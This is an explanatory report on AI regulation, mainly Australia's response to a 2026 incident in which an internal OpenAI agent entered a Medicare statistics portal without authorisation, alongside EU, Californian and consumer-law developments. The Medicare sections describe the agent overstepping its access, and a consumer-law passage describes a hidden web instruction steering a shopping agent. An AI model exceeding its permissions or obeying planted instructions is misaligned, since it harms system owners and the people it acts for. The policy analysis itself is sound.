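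Critics worried mainly about delay. After a government roundtable in August 2025, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, pledged to oversee a gap analysis, which one expert called dithering, according to AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, supported gap analyses in its submission, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, but had reservations about pausing AI-specific law in the meantime. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, proposed a quick gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The commission replied that guardrails designed that way could not have made clear how they fitted with other rules.

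The commission has the better argument on economy-wide rules, which are bound to overlap with existing law. Its argument is weaker for a narrow duty on the few companies that build frontier models, because such a duty would duplicate much less existing law. Its recommendation also has no deadline beyond "as soon as possible", so a government that wants to avoid a decision could keep commissioning reviews.

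The commission would give each gap analysis to the agency that knows the relevant use of AI. This suits medical devices, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and perhaps no agency will feel responsible for a weakness in the model itself. The commission wants agencies to work closely with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which could help because it has the task of collecting gap reports from regulators.

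### A survey as a substitute

In a press release titled *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (19 August 2025), the campaign group Australians for AI Safety presented its "AI Legislation Stress Test", a survey, as an answer to the call for a gap analysis. The organisers asked 64 experts in AI and public policy about five threats, including the misuse of openly downloadable models and AI agents that act without authorisation. Large majorities rated current government measures inadequate for all five, including 86% for misuse of open models and 80% for unauthorised agents.

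The experts also rated the damage from misuse of dangerous capabilities as "severe", which on the survey's scale meant 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic harm. Another 42% of experts chose "catastrophic".

The experts surveyed may be right, but these numbers warrant caution, and the 86% figure can't be generalised to experts as a whole. The organisers described the experts as coming from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but their release did not explain how they were chosen. People who worry about AI may well have been more willing to take part. The lead author, Greg Sadler, works for Good Ancestors, a policy group that was already campaigning for an Australian AI Act, as a release carried in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit* (2025), illustrates. The group also included the survey's results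 in *Horizon 2*, its submission to the home affairs department.

The choice of threats probably also affected the results. In The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the organisers explained that they had borrowed the method from Britain's national risk assessment and applied it to "cross-cutting" threats. Regulators are least likely to have covered threats that cut across all their areas. The organisers also conceded that existing regulators have most AI risks under control, a view quite close to the Productivity Commission's.

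More fundamentally, asking experts whether the law is adequate is different from reading the law. A rating of "inadequate" might mean that no statute applies, that one applies but isn't enforced, or only that the respondent wants more done, and each calls for a different remedy. The survey is more useful as a list of areas of law to examine. Sadler's point that businesses can't manage risks built into someone else's model is a good reason to start with the developer's duties.

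### Choosing a remedy and getting it through parliament

A minister who has a gap analysis should know which party to target and why existing law falls short. New legislation is one option, usually the slowest. In the Zero Energy case, guidance came first. The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day of the institute's report and told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

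Guidance of this kind can change what the law requires without changing its wording. British data protection law tells companies to consider the "state of the art" when deciding what security is appropriate. If a model can break into a hardened network for $168, defences that were appropriate in 2024 may no longer be, and the privacy regulator could reach that conclusion without new legislation. Enforcing existing law this way takes little effort, but it leaves companies unsure what they must do until a regulator or court decides a case.

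Where an existing statute gives them the power, ministers could also use delegated legislation to set requirements, such as deadlines for installing security updates in hospitals and power stations. A general duty on developers to keep up their safeguards would probably need a new statute. The usual mistake is to choose the remedy that looks most decisive. Banning a model after Zero Energy, for example, would not have stopped the AI-assisted attacks already happening in Britain with older and cheaper models.

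The department's officials then instruct the drafters, who need the policy in definite terms. "Models that are dangerous at hacking" is too vague, because a company has to be able to tell whether the law covers its product. A definition that names a particular test can go out of date, as in the email agent example. One written in April 2026 and based on the institute's earlier network would have been out of date by December. The Zero Energy network can't measure how much better the next model is, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. A broad duty, such as taking reasonable steps to prevent misuse, lasts longer but gives companies less certainty.

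To pass a law, Parliament needs a bill that its members can understand, time to debate it and a majority. Many bills never pass. A member of the House of Lords introduced a private member's bill on AI regulation in March 2025. According to the Productivity Commission, it had still not reached its second reading, the first full debate, by December. Private members' bills don't get the priority that government bills do. Amendments can also move a bill away from the evidence that prompted it, and a technical finding may be a year or two out of date by the final vote.

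### Laws with a built-in update

Some lawmakers have tried to speed up this process by including provisions for updates in the law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, which is just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters would put it over. The threshold is easy to check before anyone runs a safety test, but it measures the amount of computing used in training, not how dangerous the model is. Better training methods can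 make a model below the threshold as capable as an older one above it.

The act has two ways of dealing with this. Under Article 51, the European Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, the EU's form of delegated legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a particular model, and the Commission can then place the model in the systemic-risk class even if it falls below the threshold. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

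This is the clearest legal route from a test result to a binding duty without a new bill, because the act lists evaluations of a model's capabilities among the things for the Commission to consider. It would add little for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is almost certainly over the threshold already, but it could matter more for the smaller open models that criminals use. When the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, there was no record of the route being used, the threshold was still the original 10^25, and the Commission was still recruiting the panel.

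The act also provides for slower reviews. As enacted in 2024, it requires the Commission to assess every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and to evaluate the act more broadly every few years. The Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act, but a new ban must go through the full legislative process.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, has a weaker mechanism. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each year the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and its developers and recommend any updates to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and they will take effect only if legislators pass another bill. Still, the annual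 review makes legislators less likely to overlook the threshold, and an institute's test results could be useful evidence for the review.

### How public harm changed the law faster

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, the day after the British institute published its cyber results. A public scandal prompted the ban, and the process took about eleven months.

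Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The results often appeared in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The victims and everyone else could see the pictures, so nobody needed an evaluation to establish that the model could make them.

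The legal check was also fairly simple. A 2024 EU directive already required member states to make publishing such images a crime by June 2027, but it was aimed mainly at the people who made and shared them, which left a gap for companies that offered the tool. In the months after the scandal, the Parliament and the member states' governments both added a ban to the Digital Omnibus, a bill already under negotiation that was mostly about other things. The amended act, in force since July, also bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material.

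Visible harm helps persuade legislators to change the law, and it helps a great deal if a suitable bill is already under consideration. An institute's finding usually has neither advantage, because it often concerns harm that hasn't happened yet and may come when there is no relevant bill. But a law passed after a scandal comes too late for the people already harmed, and preventing that delay is one of the main reasons to test models.

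### No statute yet

No statute is publicly traceable to a specific finding by an AI safety institute. A convincing case would require a provision that lawmakers adopted because of a particular result, preferably with that result cited in the official papers on the bill. A minister praising the institute's work would not be enough.

California's SB 53 comes closest to a law built on technical advice, but the advice did not come from an AI safety institute. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of scholars to study the regulation of frontier models, and SB 53 drew on their 2025 report. The scholars reviewed existing evidence and did not test models themselves. Australia's planned "failure to prevent" offence followed a breach of a Medicare website rather than a test result.

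No statute can be traced to the institutes' work, but this is only weak evidence that they have no influence. The oldest institute is three years old, and a major law can easily take that long. Much of their advice is also private, so any influence may leave no public record.

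## What part did Australia's institute play after an AI agent entered a Medicare portal?

On the public record, the institute played a small part. It heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI reported it to another agency, and then helped the prime minister's department review the incident. The reviewers had to consider whether existing law was good enough, which is close to the job ministers had given the institute in November 2025.

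### Ninety-two days

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an online portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the entry at around 4am to 5am in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and in Coordinated Universal Time, which computer logs commonly use, so the two dates in circulation refer to the same event.

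The timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released to parliament on 23 November. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Prime Minister Albanese later said that the agent did not appear to have obtained anyone's personal details, and he called the incident "minor" in terms of privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post relaying reporting by the Guardian and Reuters.

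OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email in a daily inbox check the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, around 19 September, as did the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the government's response to major cyber incidents.

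About 92 days passed between the breach and the institute learning of it. OpenAI took up to 54 of them to find the breach in its own records and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine to tell the institute. A law requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them would have saved about 26 days, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks in which OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. Shortening those would take a duty to monitor agents while they run. No duty on companies would have made the government pass on the email any faster.

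The institute's agreements with frontier companies gave it no early warning of the breach. Testing before release probably wouldn't have helped either, because the model was not public and the breach happened during OpenAI's internal work. An institute that sees only finished or nearly finished products will miss this kind of risk, however good its tests are.

### A review with the institute as a collaborator

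The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the terms for a rapid review on 24 September, less than a week after the institute heard the news. The *Terms of Reference* put PM&C in charge, "in collaboration with" the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the signals intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Bot Mutiny also lists the Office of AI as a participant.

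The reviewers had to determine whether the country's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit to prepare for, and respond to, a cyber incident involving AI. The terms asked for recommendations on five subjects:

- what companies and others should have to report about AI incidents, to whom, and above what threshold
- how government agencies should share information and who should do what
- what AI firms should owe the government in notification and cooperation
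- whether existing laws, penalties and enforcement are enough to deter AI-driven cyber incidents
- how to protect government networks from AI

The fourth subject is a request for a narrow gap analysis, which covers deterrence of cyber incidents but leaves out most of consumer, privacy and discrimination law. Still, it gave the institute a formal place in a review of whether legislation was adequate. The terms did not divide the work among the collaborators, so the institute may have helped with the legal question or only explained the agent's behaviour.

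The review took less than seven weeks. Some of the reviewers were examining their own conduct, which was an obvious weakness. Services Australia had left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half, and then helped assess the government's response. But the people who handled an incident know most about it, and a slower outside inquiry might have reported too late to influence the AI bill the government was already planning.

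PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had good procedures for malicious cyber activity but had not designed them for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so the government did not consider its wider implications for policy and regulation early on. Nobody had told the institute's staff about the incident, though they could presumably have helped resolve that uncertainty. They study what agents do without instructions, and could have told the cyber teams within a day or two whether this was an ordinary software flaw or something new.

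The review's case for regulation is mostly about incentives. PM&C wrote that the market rewards companies for developing more capable systems quickly, and that "regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety", with meaningful consequences for harmful conduct. It also wanted close cooperation with the companies, because they know most about how their models behave. It did not think goodwill was enough, so it wanted companies to be required to share information promptly and in detail. It called both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate".

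The department expected more incidents and pointed to later revelations by OpenAI and Anthropic about comparable ones outside Australia. Its summary of the case for regulation cited no evaluation by the institute. The case may still be sound, because a real breach shows better than a simulated one that agents can get into systems without permission, though one breach is little evidence of how often this happens.

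### What the review recommended on law

On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It released the findings behind them later. Three of the recommendations directly concern legislation.

Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would cover cyber incidents caused by agents and also misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. The second category could be enormous, because models do unintended things all the time. Most are trivial, and a law that required a report of each would overwhelm the government. The law would need a threshold that includes the Medicare agent but excludes a chatbot that answers in the wrong language. Setting that threshold is partly a technical job and would suit the institute. The drafters would also have to fit the new reports in with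 those that companies already make under cyber and privacy law.

Recommendation 4 is that the government should explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for AI developers and others who disclose them. The review compared these to Australia's "Limited Use" protections, which date from 2024. Under those rules, regulators generally cannot use what a company tells the cyber agencies about an incident to penalise it, though they can still act on evidence they find elsewhere. Such protection probably matters most for near misses, because nobody outside the company would otherwise hear of them.

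Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal law options, in consultation with the federal police, the home affairs department and other agencies. One option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. Another is a new offence for a company whose AI model engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The review did not recommend creating the offence, and by accepting Recommendation 8 the government agreed only to consider it. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported that no other country had legislated for liability on those terms.

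The offence is new for AI, but Australia already has a similar one for foreign bribery. Under a law in force since 2024, an Australian company commits a crime if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew of the bribe. This approach is attractive for AI because perhaps nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to enter the portal or knew that it had. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

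Much would depend on what counts as "reasonable steps". According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't. Whether it was unreasonable not to have that monitoring in June depends on what other developers were doing and what they could have foreseen, and a testing institute knows more about both than most prosecutors do. If parliament creates the offence, the institute's published findings could be used as evidence of what a careful developer should have known.

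The recommendations also conflict to some extent. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report an incident, especially if nobody else has noticed it. The usual answer is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes, as the Limited Use rules roughly do, and to punish concealment more heavily than the original failure. That can work, but the drafters would need to write the protection and the offence together, and the review names the Attorney-General's Department as responsible only for the offence.

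None of this will affect OpenAI's position over the June breach. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that the company will not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws had they been in force. That is a little worrying, since the Medicare breach is the one case everyone involved had studied. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted to go further and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable, because fines hardly hurt such wealthy companies.

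### Six planned duties and a regulator

The standards Albanese announced on 10 November would put six duties on frontier companies. The table lists them as Bot Mutiny relayed them, with an assessment of how each relates to the Medicare case.

| Planned duty | Bearing on the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment | Strong, because it would cover agents that a company runs internally |
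| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Fairly strong, if "serious" includes unauthorised access by an agent |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Strong for the four weeks after OpenAI recorded the breach, none for the eight weeks before |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Depends on whether evaluators can reach unreleased models |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Weak, though a published promise is easier to hold a company to |
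| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | Weak for this case, but it could keep the other duties current |

The government's reviewers asked it to consider mandatory incident reporting. Albanese went further the same day and said that the new standards would require it, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to object in principle, since Kwon had already told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents.

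It is much less clear how the planned regulator would relate to the institute. Neither Xinhua nor Bot Mutiny reported how work would be divided between the two bodies, or who would carry out the independent evaluations. The institute is the natural candidate because it already has testers and working relationships with the companies. But the government could also let companies hire private evaluators, or give the regulator its own laboratory. If the institute gets the job, companies might treat it differently once its results could lead to a fine. The government will also have to decide in the bill whether the regulator and the institute should be separate bodies.

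All of this was still a proposal in early December 2026. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had not set a date. Until parliament passes a bill, the six duties are not binding, the regulator does not exist, and the criminal law on an AI agent's break-in is the same as it was in June. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review also sets no reporting rule or start date.

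### Parliament's own advice

A parliamentary committee, set up three weeks before OpenAI's email, was giving advice at the same time. Both houses established the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee included members from the government, the opposition and the crossbench.

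It sent early advice to Albanese on the night of 12 October and used the Medicare breach as its main example of why Australia needed stronger safeguards. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia, and it wanted an immediate review of the protections on the government's own data.

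The proposal for embedded experts suits this breach better than testing before release does, because someone inside OpenAI with access to its records might have seen the August entry and told the Australian government a month earlier. The early-access proposal is weaker because it gives Australia leverage only over companies that want to train models there, and they can easily train elsewhere. It would also give access to security agencies rather than the institute, at least as Xinhua described it.

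The letter soon led to a dispute about the committee's independence. David Pocock, an independent senator, said the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before the committee sent it. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), AAP saw the markings, which included several suggestions from a senior adviser and the word "fine" beside some passages. Pocock worried that the government was using the committee for political purposes. The committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, and co-chair, Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, insisted that it worked independently, and Briskey said its members had reached consensus on the letter.

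An adviser's notes show that the recipient of the advice had a chance to shape it in advance, though they don't prove that anyone changed it. The public knows this only because a senator objected, and senators can object much more freely than the public servants at the institute.

The committee's final report followed in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee wanted a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI, alongside the safety regulator that Albanese had announced two weeks earlier. The committee's clearest advice on existing law was about copyright. It said that creators should be paid when companies train models on their work, and that the government should set up a way to enforce this, with penalties. It also recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers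 earlier, before introducing AI tools.

That account mentions the regulator but not the institute. This is only slight evidence about whether the report mentions the institute, since the article was written for small businesses. The recommendations are not law, and the government has not yet decided what to do with them. A standing committee could still be useful to the institute. In its October letter, the committee had suggested that such a body carry out rapid reviews of new regulation when needed. The standing committee could also call the institute's staff to give evidence in public, which would leave a public record of their advice.

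### Testing, the incident or politics?

The government changed its approach to AI about two months before it knew of the breach. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported that a Senate committee called in November 2024 for dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The committee wanted general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to be on the high-risk list. In December 2025 the government chose to rely mainly on existing law, but by mid-July 2026 it had changed direction and announced the Office of AI and a set of Australian standards for AI.

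The opposition was pushing too. When parliament created the joint committee in August, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, said they were pleased that the government had backed "the Opposition's initiative". Politicians like to take credit, so the phrase may overstate the opposition's role. But support from both main parties for the committee shows that AI was already a political issue before anyone in Canberra had heard about the agent.

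The incident seems to have changed the legislation's purpose. In July, the government was promising protection for creative workers and clear rules for data centres, as Gupta reported in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (2026). By November, it was promising security controls, incident notification and a safety regulator. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, presented the package as the government's response to the Medicare breach. The notification duty in particular addresses a failure that officials had just experienced.

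The incident probably doesn't account for all six duties, though. Publishing a safety framework would have done little to keep an agent out of a statistics portal, and California had already required large frontier developers to do so in SB 53. The review also had a chapter on regulatory approaches abroad. The government may well have been planning some of these duties before September, or borrowed them from other countries, and then seen the breach as a good reason to announce them. Without the breach, Australia would probably still have had an AI bill in 2027, but quite possibly with weaker safety provisions.

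The institute's testing played no visible part in any of this. OpenAI found the breach by searching through its own past runs, which was the closest thing to a test. Without that search there would have been no email, no review and no public incident. The event that made Australia's safety legislation urgent therefore depended on a company looking for its own mistakes and then admitting to one. A reporting law would defeat its own purpose if it discouraged companies from looking.

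### The institute's contribution

The institute was a named collaborator in the review from the start, and it was among the bodies that learned of the breach nine days late. PM&C's executive summary attributes no finding to it, and the terms of reference give it no task of its own.

The idea that companies should report "misaligned behaviour", and not only security breaches, is weak evidence of the institute's influence. It sounds like the work of people who study AI safety, but PM&C had already described the incident as "mis-aligned activity" in the terms of reference, before the review began, and the Office of AI could just as easily have supplied the idea.

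To judge how much the institute contributed, we would need to know whether its staff examined the agent's records or tested the same model themselves, and whether they commented on the adequacy of the criminal law or left that to the lawyers. The Attorney-General's Department is now considering the new offence in consultation with the police, home affairs and unnamed "other agencies", and it isn't clear whether these include the institute. If the department does consult it, the institute could explain which precautions were available to developers in June 2026 and what they would have cost. Lawyers will need to know this before they can say what a reasonable step is, and they can't easily work it out themselves.

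## How does an institute's work bear on consumer law?

The offence and the six duties planned after the Medicare breach are aimed at companies that build AI. Most Australians are more likely to have trouble with a shop's chatbot, which the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) already covers. An institute's tests can help someone prove a breach of that law but are much less likely to show that the law needs changing. No consumer case or reform in Australia, the United States or the EU is publicly known to have relied on an institute's findings.

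The Australian Consumer Law covers the whole economy, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces it with state agencies. The parts that matter most for AI products are the ban on misleading conduct, the consumer guarantees, and manufacturers' liability for safety defects.

### Misleading conduct

A regulator or customer has to prove that a business, while trading, did something that misled people or was likely to. Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) explains that a business can break this rule even if it acts honestly and reasonably. Another section bans particular false statements, including those about refund rights, and courts can fine companies for making them. A customer who wants damages must also prove that the conduct caused a loss.

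An evaluation can help show that a system is likely to mislead, because it measures how often the system gives a false answer. The ACCC has already won a case with similar evidence. In 2022 a court fined the hotel-comparison site Trivago A$44.7 million because its algorithm's results made its claims misleading. Evidence showed that in about two-thirds of listings, the offer the site highlighted was not the cheapest.

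Tests help less when the complaint is about something left out. In an example from Treasury, a shop's chatbot recommends appliances from the shop's own range and doesn't mention that a rival sells one for less. That is usually lawful, but it may be misleading if the shop let customers expect a comparison of every seller. Their expectations depend on the shop's website and advertising, which someone testing only the model would never see.

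### An invented example: refund rights

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. A tester holds 400 conversations with it about returning faulty goods. In 12 of them, the assistant says the shop never gives refunds on sale items. This is false, because the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) gives customers a right to a refund for a major fault, even on sale items.

The error rate is 12 out of 400, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If 5,000 customers a month ask the assistant similar questions, roughly 85 to 260 of them would get the wrong answer. The result would help the ACCC show that a customer's complaint was not about an isolated error. The shop can't defend itself by citing the 97% of answers that were correct, because correct answers to other customers don't make a false answer true.

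The figure's usefulness depends on how the test was run. If the tester used the underlying model without the shop's instructions and returns policy, the result is weak evidence about the shop. If the tester chose confusing questions that customers rarely ask, 3% is probably too high. The interval is also valid only if the conversations were independent. If the tester asked 40 questions ten times each, and all 12 errors came from two of the questions, the real uncertainty is much larger.

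Nobody in the test was a customer either. The ACCC would want to know what the assistant told real people, and it can make the shop hand over its records. The test is probably most useful as a reason for the ACCC to request those records.

The statute's ban already covers the assistant's false answers, so the institute should send the result to the ACCC. If it instead told Treasury that the law needed updating, it would be recommending a rule that already exists. Some people told Treasury that liability without fault was hard on small businesses, because AI systems "hallucinate" (make things up). Treasury replied that this was no reason to reconsider the ban, and that businesses have to make sure their technology is fit for purpose.

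Courts seem unlikely to create a gap in consumer law by holding that a chatbot's answers are not the shop's conduct. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected much the same argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

### Consumer guarantees

The ACL guarantees that goods are of acceptable quality, that services are provided with due care and skill, and that both are fit for their purpose. A customer who wants a repair, replacement or refund has to show that the product failed but not why, which helps a lot when the product is an AI system that even its maker can't fully explain.

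The guarantees also protect businesses, generally for purchases under $100,000. Treasury describes a small business that pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf chatbot. If the chatbot misleads customers, the business is liable to them, but it may be able to recover from the supplier because the chatbot was not fit for purpose.

An institute could help most with the second dispute in the refund example. The supplier will say that no chatbot is perfect. If an institute had put the same 400 questions to several competing products and most had made one or two errors, 12 errors would look poor, but if most had made 15, the shop would have a harder case.

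Compensation for further losses is harder to get because the customer must prove that the fault caused them. Many customers struggle to get problems resolved even with ordinary products. Treasury cites a 2023 survey in which 31% of consumers who had recently had a problem and acted on it still had no resolution.

### Safety defects

Someone injured by a product can claim against its manufacturer, without proving carelessness, if the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect and this defect caused the injury. If a talking toy encouraged children to hurt themselves in some share of test conversations, that rate would be good evidence that the toy was defective, but not that the defect injured a particular child.

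An institute's work could also affect the manufacturer's defences. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time of supply was not good enough for anyone, not just the manufacturer, to discover the defect. If an institute had published a test showing the weakness before the toy went on sale, this defence would almost certainly fail. An institute can therefore strengthen consumer law by publishing its results, without recommending anything. But if an institute had tested the toy carefully and missed the problem, that could support the manufacturer's defence.

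Testing cannot settle two legal questions. The first is whether an AI product counts as goods or a service, which can be hard to say. Safety-defect liability covers only goods. The Federal Court decided in 2016, in a case against the games company Valve, that downloaded software counts as goods, but some of the data supplied with it may not. A chatbot that runs on its maker's computers is harder to classify. The second question is whether the liability extends to psychological harm. The statute's definition of personal injury excludes mental harm that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury thought a claim for such harm might still succeed in the right case, but no court had yet applied these rules to any psychological harm.

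### What the Treasury review found

Australia's Treasury reviewed whether the Australian Consumer Law was still fit to protect consumers and support businesses as AI spread. It published a discussion paper in October 2024, gave people four weeks to respond, held two roundtables and analysed the statute and court decisions. In its report a year later, Treasury concluded that the law was "generally well adapted" to AI, that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission needed no new powers because of AI, and that Australians had protection similar to or better than that of consumers in the EU, Britain and Singapore.

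Treasury proposed some clarifications:

- The definition of "goods" could expressly mention digital products.
- The definition of "manufacturer" still refers to someone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods", and could expressly cover makers of digital products.
- A manufacturer can currently defend itself by showing that a defect did not exist at the time of supply. This makes less sense for a product that its maker keeps updating, so the defence could depend on when the maker gave up control.
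- The ACCC's educational material could include more examples involving software.

The change to the time-of-supply defence matters most for AI. A company could sell a safe product in March and make it dangerous with an update in June. An institute that had tested both versions could show when the defect appeared. Under the current wording, that evidence might help the company by proving that the product was safe when sold. Treasury found this legal gap, or at least area of doubt, by reading the statute.

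Treasury's press release *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) described the proposals as "a handful of minor changes". The government planned to consult the states, which share responsibility for the Australian Consumer Law, and make the changes "when appropriate".

Treasury's conclusion is convincing on the legal rules but weaker on whether consumers can use them. On several points, such as the burden of proof, Treasury said it had too little evidence that change was needed. But its evidence came mostly from submissions, roundtables and past cases, few of which were court decisions about AI, and it did not test any AI products. People had often complained that opaque AI systems make claims hard to prove, yet Treasury decided that examining this problem in detail was outside the review's scope. An institute could have supplied some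 of the missing evidence, but the government did not announce one until the month after the report.

### Surveillance pricing and agents that shop

On 20 July 2026, ministers announced an examination of consumer law that would cover surveillance pricing and agentic commerce. The law firm Gadens defines surveillance pricing as using AI and personal data to set each customer's price according to what they seem willing to pay. In agentic commerce, AI agents make purchases for people with little human oversight.

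Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, found it hard to understand why consumer risks were suddenly a priority when Treasury had just said that the law was basically fit for purpose. The two positions can be reconciled, though not perfectly.

Surveillance pricing can be honest. An airline might infer from someone's browsing that they need to get to a funeral and charge them an extra $200. If it shows the price clearly and doesn't claim that everyone pays the same, it may not have misled anyone. Treasury had noted that secretly personalised prices could lead to more misleading conduct, but it didn't ask whether openly personalised prices should be legal. That is a question about fairness, which can't be settled by finding that the ban on misleading conduct works well.

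Treasury found no evidence that the rules for holding companies responsible were unsuitable for AI, but it said they might need another look for agentic AI. The ban on misleading conduct has developed mainly around people who read and decide for themselves. If a seller hides an instruction in a web page that makes an agent choose the most expensive kettle, the agent's owner has never seen the page, and it isn't obvious who has been misled. The seller, the agent's developer and the owner could each blame one of the others.

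The July announcement is consistent with the review's findings, but it fits poorly with the reassuring way the government presented them. Treasury had asked whether the protections were suitable as well as whether they applied, and it could have examined pricing more closely. The ministers did not explain what had changed in nine months.

Australia's institute could usefully test shopping agents by building mock shops and measuring how often the agents overspend, prefer sponsored products or obey hidden instructions. The Australian Government said in the same announcement that the institute had begun testing frontier systems and had finished a project with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, on the risks of several agents interacting. Ministers did not say that either had prompted the new consumer work.

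Surveillance pricing suits the institute less well because the important evidence is in retailers' pricing systems and customer data, which the ACCC can demand. Money is also a constraint. Fraser puts the institute's budget at $29.9 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, and thinks that is too little for everything the government expects of it.

### The digital duty of care

Australia's Parliament passed a digital duty of care on 25 November 2026, two years after the government promised one. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), the law sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots, and requires them to protect Australians from seriously harmful material and conduct. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, will enforce it.

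The duty differs from most of the ACL mainly in timing, because it requires companies to look for risks in advance, whereas a consumer claim usually follows a failure. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that companies must assess their risks every year, including those from addictive features. Children may still use chatbots, but Kate Chaney, the independent MP, added protections for them against chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes.

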